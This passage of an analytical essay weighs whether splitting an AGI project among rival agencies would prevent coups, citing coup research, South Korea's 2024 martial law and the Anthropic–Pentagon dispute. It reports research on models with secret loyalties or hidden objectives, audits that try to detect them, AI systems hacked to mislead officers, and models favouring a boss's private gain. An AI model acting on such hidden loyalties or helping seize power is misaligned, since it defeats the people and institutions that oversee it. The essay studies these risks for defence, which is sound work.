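The test gets harder as the number of agencies grows. With two agencies, a captured agency's chance of success must be below 53% of a sole holder's, and with five it must be below 24%. The test is also harder if captured agencies work together. In the three-agency example, a usurper has a 2.8% chance of capturing two or more. If those agencies are then as likely to succeed as a sole holder, resistance must cut a single captured agency's chance of success to below about 30% of a sole holder's.

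Bunn describes a similar trade-off for nuclear guards. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but it also copes better with one. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, while a force of twenty would barely be affected. A larger force can also adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. Having rival AGI systems is like outnumbering the traitor, and a shared veto is like the two-person rule.

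The evidence from armies is encouraging about resistance to coups, but rival AI agencies would face a harder test. The counterweights in De Bruin's data made coups fail more often but did not deter them. If the number of attempts stays the same, any fall in the success rate makes the ruler safer, but rival AI agencies would also have to make up for a larger number of possible usurpers. About half of coup attempts succeed, so with 2.7 times as many attempts, the success rate would have to fall to 37% of its usual level, or about 18%, to keep the risk the same. A guard that cut the success rate from 50% to 35% would be well worth having in an army, but with 2.7 times as many attempts, the risk would still be almost twice as high as before.

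New security forces seem to provoke coup attempts in their first year. If new AI agencies did the same, the risk would be highest just after the government divided the project, when the agencies might also be least able to resist a coup.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each of the three agencies is as easy to capture as a single agency holding AGI alone. A sole holder is a greater prize and may attract more determined plotters. If division cut each agency's chance of capture to about 3.5%, the chance of capturing at least one would be back to 10%, and any resistance would be a gain. But division could also raise each agency's chance of capture. Bunn warned that facilities which hire guards in a hurry may check their backgrounds less thoroughly, and cited evidence that some American nuclear plants did so after the attacks of September 2001. If hurried recruitment raised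 each AI agency's chance of capture to 15%, the chance of capturing at least one would be 39%, and resistance would have to cut the plotters' success rate to about a quarter of what it would be against a sole holder.

A government can also combine the designs. Suppose each of three rival agencies could use its system only when two officials approved, and each official independently had a 10% chance of being captured. Each agency's chance of capture would be 1%, and the chance of at least one being captured would be about 3%. But a single agency with the same rule would have a risk of only 1%. To justify having three, the rivals would have to reduce the chance of success for a usurper who had captured one agency to about a third of what it would be without them.

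## Whether rival agencies could stop a seizure carried out with AI

The other agencies could cut a usurper's chances that far only if they had both the means and a reason to resist. The guards who defeated coups had their own chain of command, enough force to matter, a stake in the old government and some time to react. AI could weaken each of these conditions. Several agencies may also depend on copies of the same software, a problem that palace guards did not have.

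### A coup that needs few people

Loyal troops usually get time to react because plotters have to recruit, move and win over other people. A plotter with obedient AI systems can skip much of this, and one who works only with AI has no commanders who might inform. In the earlier example, where each officer had a 5% chance of informing, a plot involving fifteen unit commanders had only a 46% chance of staying secret.

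De Bruin's cases suggest that losing the obstacles to coordination would not matter much by itself, since they played a small part in defeating the coups she studied. The greater loss would come during the coup, because if robots did most of the fighting, there would be few undecided soldiers whose choice of side could defeat it.

An army of human soldiers could lose this protection too. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system because it is better than the alternatives. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would be what Singh calls "making a fact", but done without a radio station, and officers may trust an adviser they use every day more than they would trust a broadcast. A rival agency with a separate AI adviser could contradict the message, as loyal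 troops in Kenya did after they retook the radio station.

Rival agencies might also have too little time to respond. Forethought expects advanced systems to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At that rate, six hours of planning would take one to twelve minutes. A plotter who had to bring vehicles or drones to the capital would still give some warning, because they take time to travel. But someone who took over weapons already in the capital might finish before the head of a rival agency had read the first alert.

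The rival agency could respond as quickly as an AI carrying out a seizure only if its own AI had permission to act without waiting for a person, but that AI might mistake routine work for a coup. If the chance of such a mistake were 0.1% each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 31%. One compromise is to let the system take reversible steps at once, such as disconnecting a network or repairing a security flaw, and leave the use of force to people. That might at least delay the plotter, as a palace guard does by holding out for a few hours.

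### Whose interests an agency would defend

Palace guards fought coups because they expected the new rulers to disband them. An AI system has no career to protect, so an agency's interest in resisting has to come from its staff, or from AI they control. In an agency with thousands of staff, many people would lose out in a coup. If a director and many AI systems do all the work, only the director has to change sides for the agency to stop resisting.

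Forethought describes a fictional national project, Project Prometheus, whose head has broad authority and gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that obey only the head. The project still has its own name, budget and data centres, but nobody inside it can refuse an order. Rival agencies would therefore have to keep people in jobs where their refusal would block an order, even after AI could do those jobs more cheaply.

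AI should make people more willing to resist in one respect, because a usurper with capable AI could later replace every human supporter, including close allies. A promise to spare an agency is therefore worth even less than a promise to spare a palace guard. In the earlier payoff example, a commander who expected to lose the guard valued joining a successful coup at 2, and joined only if its chance of success was above 80%. If joining is worth only 0.5, the threshold rises to 94%. But this helps only if the staff understand the danger and still control something the plotter needs.

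There is some evidence on whether an agency's AI would side with the agency. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), So and Imas asked eight models for investment advice in 5,757 trials. Two sentences in the instructions told each model whether it reported to a company's chief executive, its board or an outside auditor. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income met a target, which the company could reach by cutting research or marketing. When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with an extra 4.3 points for models that reported to the auditor.

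The gap of 3.8 points is small, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 6.5% of the time. A follow-up gave clearer results. Models that reported to the chief executive cut an extra 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 points when it was another executive's. Five of the eight models cut significantly more when their chief executive's bonus was at risk.

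The experiment used older models in a business setting, which is very different from a coup, but it suggests that copies of one model can lean towards different bosses, as rival agencies would need them to, without retraining. However, So and Imas found that the models favoured the boss's private gain at the company's expense. An agency's AI might therefore help its own director to plot as readily as it would resist a plot by another agency's director.

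### How a lead undoes an equal split

Two agencies with the same budget and the same chips can still be badly matched. If one agency's AI systems are ten times as productive as the other's, the agencies have 10/11 and 1/11 of the total capability. Their effective number is then about 1.2, compared with 2 for an equal pair. An army of 100,000 with a guard of 10,000 has the same effective number.

Small guard forces have defeated coups when they were in the right place, usually near the ruler. A weaker agency might have a similar advantage if it controlled the electricity supply or had people beside an off-switch in the data centre. That advantage would disappear if the stronger agency could hack whatever the weaker one relied on.

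Leads among today's AI companies are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than at any time since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

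An agency without access to one of these models would be further behind. The best models with openly published weights have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and by six or seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that probably matters most here. Gaps can persist. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI has never measured a gap of less than four months.

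What a lead is worth depends on the pace of progress. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the useful work an AI system can do with a given set of chips grows tenfold each year. A lead of seven weeks then makes an agency 10^(7/52), or about 1.4, times as productive as its rival. If progress runs at twice that pace, productivity grows a hundredfold each year and every lead counts for more:

| Lead | Advantage at tenfold growth a year | Effective number | Advantage at twice the pace | Effective number |
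|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.4 times | 1.95 | 1.9 times | 1.83 |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 1.85 | 3.2 times | 1.57 |
| One year | 10 times | 1.20 | 100 times | 1.02 |

At the slower pace, agencies with leads as short as those among today's companies would be fairly evenly matched. But AI may speed up AI research, which would make leads longer and more valuable. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their strongest systems internally first, especially to automate their own research. The leading company could then extend its lead, and outsiders might not notice. Public rankings would not show it, because they cover only models that outsiders can test.

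AI has begun to speed up AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes coding agents speeding up the company's research, though unevenly.

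AI is weaker at finding new ideas by itself. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test covered only one technique, but the close rankings in October also count against a runaway lead, since AI was already speeding up research by then.

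Rival agencies might differ more in AI capability than companies do. Companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees, and secrecy would block much of that learning between agencies. The government could keep the agencies equally capable by giving them all the same model, but then they would also share its flaws.

### One flaw in every agency

A common-cause failure is one flaw that disables or corrupts several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If three agencies use one developer's model, a secret loyalty or a security hole in that model affects all three. The earlier calculation left out this risk by treating each agency's 10% chance of capture as independent, which gave a 0.1% chance that misuse was possible when all three had to approve an order.

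If there is also a 2% chance that a shared flaw gives a usurper control of every agency's decision, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%.

| Who must approve | No shared flaw | 2% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A single agency | 10% | 11.8% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| All five of five | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Nearly all the risk that remains under the unanimity rule comes from the chance of a shared flaw, so adding two more agencies would barely reduce it. Halving that chance would cut the total risk from 2.1% to 1.1%. A government that already has three agencies should therefore work next on making their systems differ, or on inspecting what they have in common. A secret loyalty in all the rival systems could leave no agency able to resist.

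*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2028 in which a foreign intelligence service corrupts a popular AI coding agent. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the faulty software it writes, and the developer discovers the problem only nine months later. Two agencies that bought their main models from different developers could still both be exposed if the same coding agent had written software for each. Forethought similarly worries that if one project's AI designs most of an army's autonomous systems in a hurry, it may reuse software, and a few flaws could then let a hacker into most of those systems.

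Some shared flaws arise without an enemy causing them. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems downplay controversies about the companies that made them. If every agency used such a system to help judge the company that supplied it, they could all make the same mistake.

### What audits can find

Agencies could reduce the shared risk by auditing a model for hidden objectives before they install it. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early trial in which four human teams examined a model with a hidden objective, and three found it.

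Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested many more models. For *AuditBench*, they built 56, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others, such as constant flattery, were less sinister. An AI auditor questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

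Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model, averaging 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

If an audit caught 58% of shared flaws, the example's 2% risk from shared flaws would fall to 0.84%, and the total risk under the unanimity rule would fall to about 0.9%. That is less than half the risk without an audit, but nine times the risk with no shared flaw. Three audits with independent mistakes would lower the total to about 0.25%.

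Repeating the same audit would probably help much less, because it would tend to miss the same behaviours each time. Using conversation alone, the auditor identified excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing tool, it identified the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animals in only 37. Agencies would therefore gain more from auditors that use different methods than from several that use the same one.

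These rates may not apply to a real project. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model as the auditor, and a stronger one might do better. They also warn that their artificial behaviours may be easier to find than problems that arise in other ways. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme persistently for a hidden master, so nobody has yet tested an audit on the most dangerous kind of secret loyalty.

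A capability lead also makes outside audits less reliable. A leading project could audit itself, but Forethought points out that the AI systems doing the audit might have secret loyalties too.

### How AI could help the defenders

AI also gives defenders some new advantages. If an agency logs everything its AI does, investigators can search the logs for preparations that human plotters would have discussed in private. Forethought notes that a single request may look innocent, and that a pattern may emerge only when reviewers compare what users asked for over many sessions with what their jobs required. But this helps only if someone outside the agency can read the logs soon enough to act on them.

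Defenders can also get new capabilities first. Forethought wants developers to give powerful hacking systems first to the people who protect AI projects, the armed forces and other critical systems, while several parties watch for misuse. If this works, a plotter who later gets the same system will find fewer vulnerabilities to exploit. The developer must withhold the system from everyone else while defenders fix the vulnerabilities, and the plan offers little protection from a plotter inside the agency making the fixes.

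Models that refuse unlawful orders could replace part of the check that human soldiers provide. But copies of a model tend to respond the same way, whereas one soldier's refusal affects only that person or unit. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that makes it obey an order to seize the capital. If a whole robot army uses that model, the whole army has a 20% chance of obeying. If the army is divided into three equal forces whose models each have a 20% chance of such a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all three obey is 0.8%. The chance that at least one obeys rises to 49%, but in most of those cases only one would obey and the other two could resist it.

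The rule is difficult to write because officials in a constitutional crisis may disagree about which order is lawful, and a model may not know enough to judge. Forethought also expects overcautious rules to make AI less useful, which would give a leader an excuse to remove them. More tentatively, it suggests a much simpler rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. A model could apply that rule without deciding who was right about the constitution, although a plotter might still use the weapons to block roads or surround a building.

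The defence closest to counterbalancing is to have AI systems from different developers check one another. Forethought suggests this but reports no test of it. *AuditBench* comes fairly close to a test, since it had an Anthropic model examine altered versions of a Meta model. But the auditing model could ask any question and was under no time pressure. A monitor during a coup would have to judge actions as they happened, and the system taking them might be much more capable than the monitor.

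### What tanks did to the risk of coups

There is very little evidence on how a new military technology changes the risk of a coup. One exception is *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022), which studied armies worldwide from 1979 to 2019 and measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers.

Coup attempts were less common where armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier, even though tanks help plotters capture buildings and frighten opponents. In the model, an army with no armoured vehicles had a 3.5% chance of a coup attempt each year, compared with 1.8% for an army with about three vehicles per 100 soldiers. The link remained after controlling for military spending, income, type of government and many other differences between countries. The data are observational, so some unmeasured difference might explain part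 of the result.

Choulis and colleagues argue that tanks deter coups because plotters cannot be sure who will join them, and if coordination fails, a fight between armoured units would kill many more soldiers than one between riflemen. Tanks are also easy to see, and their bases are usually outside the capital. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, civilians blocked the gates of some bases so that tanks could not leave.

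The finding counts against the assumption that more powerful weapons always lead to more coups. It may apply best to rival agencies whose officers know that the other agencies also have destructive systems but cannot predict what those agencies will do. According to the paper, armies probably do not usually keep their tanks in one loyal unit, so the finding provides little evidence about a single agency with all the advanced AI.

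AI lacks most of the features that seem to make tanks a deterrent. Plotters can copy and use software without anyone in the street noticing, and they need fewer officers of doubtful loyalty. Ghana's plotters chose infantry over armoured units to attack the presidential residence in 1966 because infantry was harder to detect, and AI is more like infantry in this respect. Autonomous tanks would be as visible as ordinary ones, but they would have no crews who might hesitate to kill fellow soldiers.

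The study also found that mechanisation had no effect on whether coups succeeded once they had begun. De Bruin's data show roughly the reverse for counterweights, with fewer successful coups but no fewer attempts. If tanks discourage coups because officers fear a bloody fight among themselves, that fear would protect rival AI agencies only where a plotter still needed those officers.

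## When the head of government is the one seizing power

Rulers developed counterbalancing to protect themselves. Saudi Arabia's National Guard, Kenya's General Service Unit and the forces that Asad set against his brother all ultimately took orders from the ruler. This direct control helps against plotters in the army but gives no protection from the ruler. In an executive coup, the head of government already commands the army, the guard and the police, and can order all of them to do the same thing.

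Dividing an AGI project among the Pentagon, the NSA and a civilian agency would protect less against a president than against a general. If a general misused one agency's AI, the other two agencies could resist, but a president could give orders to all three and replace any director who objected. In April 2025 President Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, without giving a public reason. A president's power to appoint all three directors could compromise every agency at once, as could a flaw shared by their AI systems.

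Dividing control might still slow a president down. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that same evening. The public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency, but not until ten months later.

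Resignations would matter less if AI could do the work of the people who resigned. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on their legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president replaces the staff anyway, and the courts give way under pressure. Forethought thinks such a government could greatly expand surveillance and censorship, and that strikes might no longer work against it.

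In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion, starting from the case for racing China to superintelligence. They argue that AI capable of overpowering a rival state would also give whoever controlled it more power at home than checks and balances could contain. Racing would make this worse because the government would have to work quickly and in secret. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so their argument is mainly a problem for people who already believe this.

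### What divided security forces do to citizens

Dividing security forces may also harm the public while protecting the ruler. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that autocrats must choose which threat to build their security services against. A ruler who mainly fears a coup creates several overlapping agencies and recruits from a narrow, trusted group, while one who mainly fears an uprising does better with a unified service that recruits widely.

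Security services designed to prevent coups tend to be more violent. Agencies that compete for the ruler's favour withhold information from each other, and officers drawn from one region or ethnic group have few contacts outside it. These services cannot identify active opponents, so they arrest and kill more people. A unified service with wide contacts can find opponents early and intimidate them, often without killing anyone.

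Greitens tests this mainly on Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's overlapping agencies, dominated by people from mainland China, killed many suspected opponents in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Chiang then had his son bring the agencies under central coordination. The killing declined, while surveillance became more thorough. In the Philippines, by contrast, President Ferdinand Marcos divided the security forces and favoured relatives and officers from his home region, and state violence increased.

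Comparing a country with itself over time rules out some other explanations, such as national culture, but not all of them. For example, a ruler who reorganises the secret police may be facing a new kind of opposition at the same time. Three countries are also a small sample.

If the pattern carried over to AI, agencies competing for a president's approval might try to outdo each other in uncovering supposed enemies. However, AI could remove one cause of the violence, because even an isolated agency could identify its opponents by using a system that reads everyone's messages. The result might resemble Taiwan's later system, with fewer killings but much closer control, and citizens would have little reason to welcome it.

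### Bodies that do not answer to the president

Separation of powers also sets institutions against each other, but it gives them different sources of authority. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on the other branches for their pay. Two executive agencies are hardly separate by this test.

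| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who can remove them | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | The president | Congress |
| Congress | Voters | Voters, or two-thirds of a member's own chamber | Congress |
| Federal courts | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress, by impeachment | Congress, which may not cut a judge's pay |
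| US state | The state's voters | The state's voters or legislature | State taxes and federal grants |
| Allied government | Its own voters or parliament | Its own voters or parliament | Its own taxes |

Formal independence would not be enough to restrain a president with AGI. Congress would need AI about as capable as the executive's to check what the executive's systems had done, and that AI would have to run on computers the president could not switch off. Forethought proposes more modest first steps, such as training and custom tools for lawmakers and judges, fellowships for technical experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that Congress closed in 1995.

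Secrecy is the next obstacle, because an AGI project would involve a lot of classified information and the executive largely controls who may see it. Forethought proposes letting whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and helping the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, examine classified uses of AI. The court that approves surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a precedent. Congress created it in 1978, after a Senate investigation exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. Its judges read secret files, but they are ordinary federal judges chosen by the chief justice. The court is an imperfect model because it usually hears only the government's side.

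An outside body also needs the power to stop the AI, but Congress has limited means of doing so. It can refuse to renew funding, but that may take months. Congress can end a national emergency declared by the president only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. Trump vetoed one in March 2019, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A president with the support of just over a third of one chamber can therefore keep emergency powers. Courts can act faster, but they rely on the executive to carry out their orders. A shared-veto design would help if Congress or a court held part of the key to the weights, because the system could not start without that part.

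States and allies are also imperfect checks on a president. Governors command the National Guard in their states, but the president can take it into federal service. An allied government is the hardest check for a president to dismiss or defund, but it could restrain an American project only if it held something essential, such as part of the key or some of the computing power. Many Americans would object to giving a foreign government that veto.

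### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and special forces set off for the building by helicopter.

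South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members, 151 of 300, demands it. Members climbed over fences to get in, while their staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. If soldiers had kept out another 40 members, the vote would have failed.

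Several officers helped to make the vote possible, according to their later testimony:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who was responsible for operations at the command that guards Seoul, held up the helicopters' permission to fly over the city, which delayed them by about 40 minutes.
- Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, the special forces commander, said that Yoon told him by phone to break down the doors and drag the members out. Kwak had sent the troops, but he did not pass on this order. Yoon denied giving it.
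- Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, another officer of the Seoul command, said that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.
- Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said that he ignored a request to help track down politicians on an arrest list.

Yoon lifted martial law at about 4.30 a.m. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. The court found that resistance by citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had helped the Assembly act quickly. This finding supports the officers' accounts in general, though some faced prosecution and had reason to exaggerate how much they resisted.

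They asked for clarification, waited, or failed to pass an order on, but hardly any of them openly rebelled. Each delay gave Assembly members more time, though delay alone would not have ended martial law. The Assembly could use the time because it had its own mandate from the voters and, unlike the American Congress, a power to end martial law that took effect without the president's signature.

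An automated army might not have given the Assembly those 40 minutes. Software could have checked the flight request in seconds, and it would probably have approved it unless its designers had programmed it to check why special forces wanted to fly to the Assembly. Robots would also have lacked South Korean officers' memory of Gwangju, where soldiers enforcing martial law killed large numbers of protesters in 1980.

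Yoon's bodyguards behaved much more like a classic counterweight, and their actions show that a force that protects a leader from coups can also protect him from the courts. When investigators came with a court warrant to arrest him on 3 January 2025, the Presidential Security Service blocked them for more than five hours, and the investigators left. Yoon was still president in name, and the service's leaders owed their posts to him. The investigators returned in much greater numbers on 15 January and detained him after most of the guards stood aside.

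### Anthropic and the Department of War

Private suppliers are another possible check on a president, since the government doesn't employ them. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War tested how much suppliers can restrain the government. The undisputed facts below come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do and that Claude was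 not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, saw the restrictions as an attempt to gain "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how to use Claude than about the uses themselves.

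At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and exclude it, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on them, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. In March the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures, noting that the government had never before given an American company this label.

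The agencies' response is relevant to a divided AGI project because it shows how quickly a single instruction can reach many agencies. Within about a week, the State, Treasury and health departments had all begun to drop Claude. So had the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to be more independent of the president. An agency loses little by giving up a software product, so this does not show that the same agencies would obey an order to help with a coup.

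Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the department's case, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for any exception to its two restrictions. But the court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change a model it had delivered, or shut one down. The restrictions existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had secretly broken them, the company would probably not have known.

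Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the label had no proper basis. But she also said the department was free to choose any AI supplier. Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it wanted to work "productively" with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

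On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit let the department exclude Claude under a separate supply-chain law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority also thought the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

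On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

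### Several suppliers, or a replacement for the one that refuses

Buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends, also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that says no. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. As of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause, so the Pentagon will tend to end up with suppliers that accept it.

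Having several suppliers makes a government easier to restrain if it needs all of them, but harder if any one will do. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 60% chance of refusing to support an illegal programme. A government with only one supplier has a 60% chance of being refused. If any of the three will do, all of them have to refuse, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. If the programme needs all three because each provides an essential part, one refusal is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

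A supplier has more power when nobody else can match its product. Weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei, and the NSA was starting to use it, according to news reports cited in the court record. But while a company far ahead of its rivals can restrain a government more effectively, it is also a greater coup risk itself.

The executive would find it harder to play companies off against each other if they all kept the same limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Forethought suggests that AI researchers at the leading laboratories go further and pledge to boycott certain uses. It thinks they would avoid antitrust problems by pledging as individuals. The researchers' bargaining power depends on how much the companies still need them, so AI that automates research would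 reduce it. A law that set the same limits for every supplier would last longer, but it would still depend on the executive obeying it when nobody outside could see what its models were doing.

### The case for undivided command

Many people think that an elected president should not need anyone's permission to use a lawful weapon. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also filed a brief for the government in the appeal, makes this argument about Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he thinks a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether an essential system will be available. Amodei conceded part of this when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

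Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist No. 70* (1788) that a single executive can act quickly and that voters know whom to blame. When several people share the power, each can shift blame to the others. An AGI project with five agencies and a board might leave the public unable to tell who had approved a disastrous order.

People who hold vetoes can abuse them too. Thailand's Move Forward party won the most seats in the 2023 election, but senators appointed by a former military government blocked its leader from becoming prime minister. In 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas defied a federal court by using the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school. President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in paratroopers to protect the students. If states had held a veto over federal force, Faubus could have blocked Eisenhower from intervening.

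These are good reasons to keep companies and appointed officials from running military operations. They are weaker reasons to deny an elected legislature the power to stop a few extreme uses. The South Korean Assembly never commanded any soldiers, and in ordinary times its power over martial law does not limit the president's command.

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes also depends on who decides what is lawful, and how soon. Yoon presented martial law as a proper use of his constitutional powers, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it was not. Soldiers that night had minutes to decide whether their orders were lawful. An AI system under a contract for "all lawful uses" would have had to decide just as quickly, or rely on the president's claim that they were.

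## What division would cost in competence and safety

Dividing an AGI project would take experts, chips and time that a single project could use to make its systems work safely. How much it would take depends partly on how suspicious the agencies are of one another.

### What coup-proofing habits would look like in an AI agency

Talmadge traced the weakness of coup-proofed armies to how they promoted officers, trained soldiers, arranged command and handled information. Each practice probably has a counterpart in an AI agency. This is only an analogy, because Talmadge's evidence concerns soldiers and nobody has measured these effects in an AI agency.

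A ruler who fears a coup holds back talented officers. The director of an AI agency might likewise pass over the best researchers, because someone who can find a hidden loyalty in a model could probably also plant one. Hiring for apparent loyalty may not improve security. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns that managers tend to trust the employees they like. It cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

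Rival agencies would need to test their AI systems together, just as armies need large exercises, because systems that work well alone may misclassify each other's actions. For example, one agency's monitoring system might flag another agency's network repair as an attack. A joint test could reveal this problem, but it would also show each agency how the other's defences respond. Agencies that might one day have to resist each other would want to keep that information secret.

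Dividing control could slow approvals. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) describes how orders in the early Soviet army were valid only if a political commissar countersigned them. During the Second World War, Soviet leaders never settled how to reconcile such control with the authority that officers needed to fight well. An AI project would face a similar problem whenever it had to repair a security flaw quickly. If three agencies each took two days to review the repair, the reviews would take six days in sequence or two days in parallel.

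Agencies might also keep safety findings from their rivals, as Saddam's commanders hid their losses. If an agency discovers that its model deceives testers, a rival that learned of this could use it to take the agency's budget, or could exploit the flaw. But if the other agencies run related models, those models may have the same flaw without the agencies knowing it.

The analogy is weakest for talent. If AI comes to do most of the research, an agency could hire for loyalty and lose little technical skill, but it would still lose people able to judge whether the AI's work was safe.

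### The debate over one project or several

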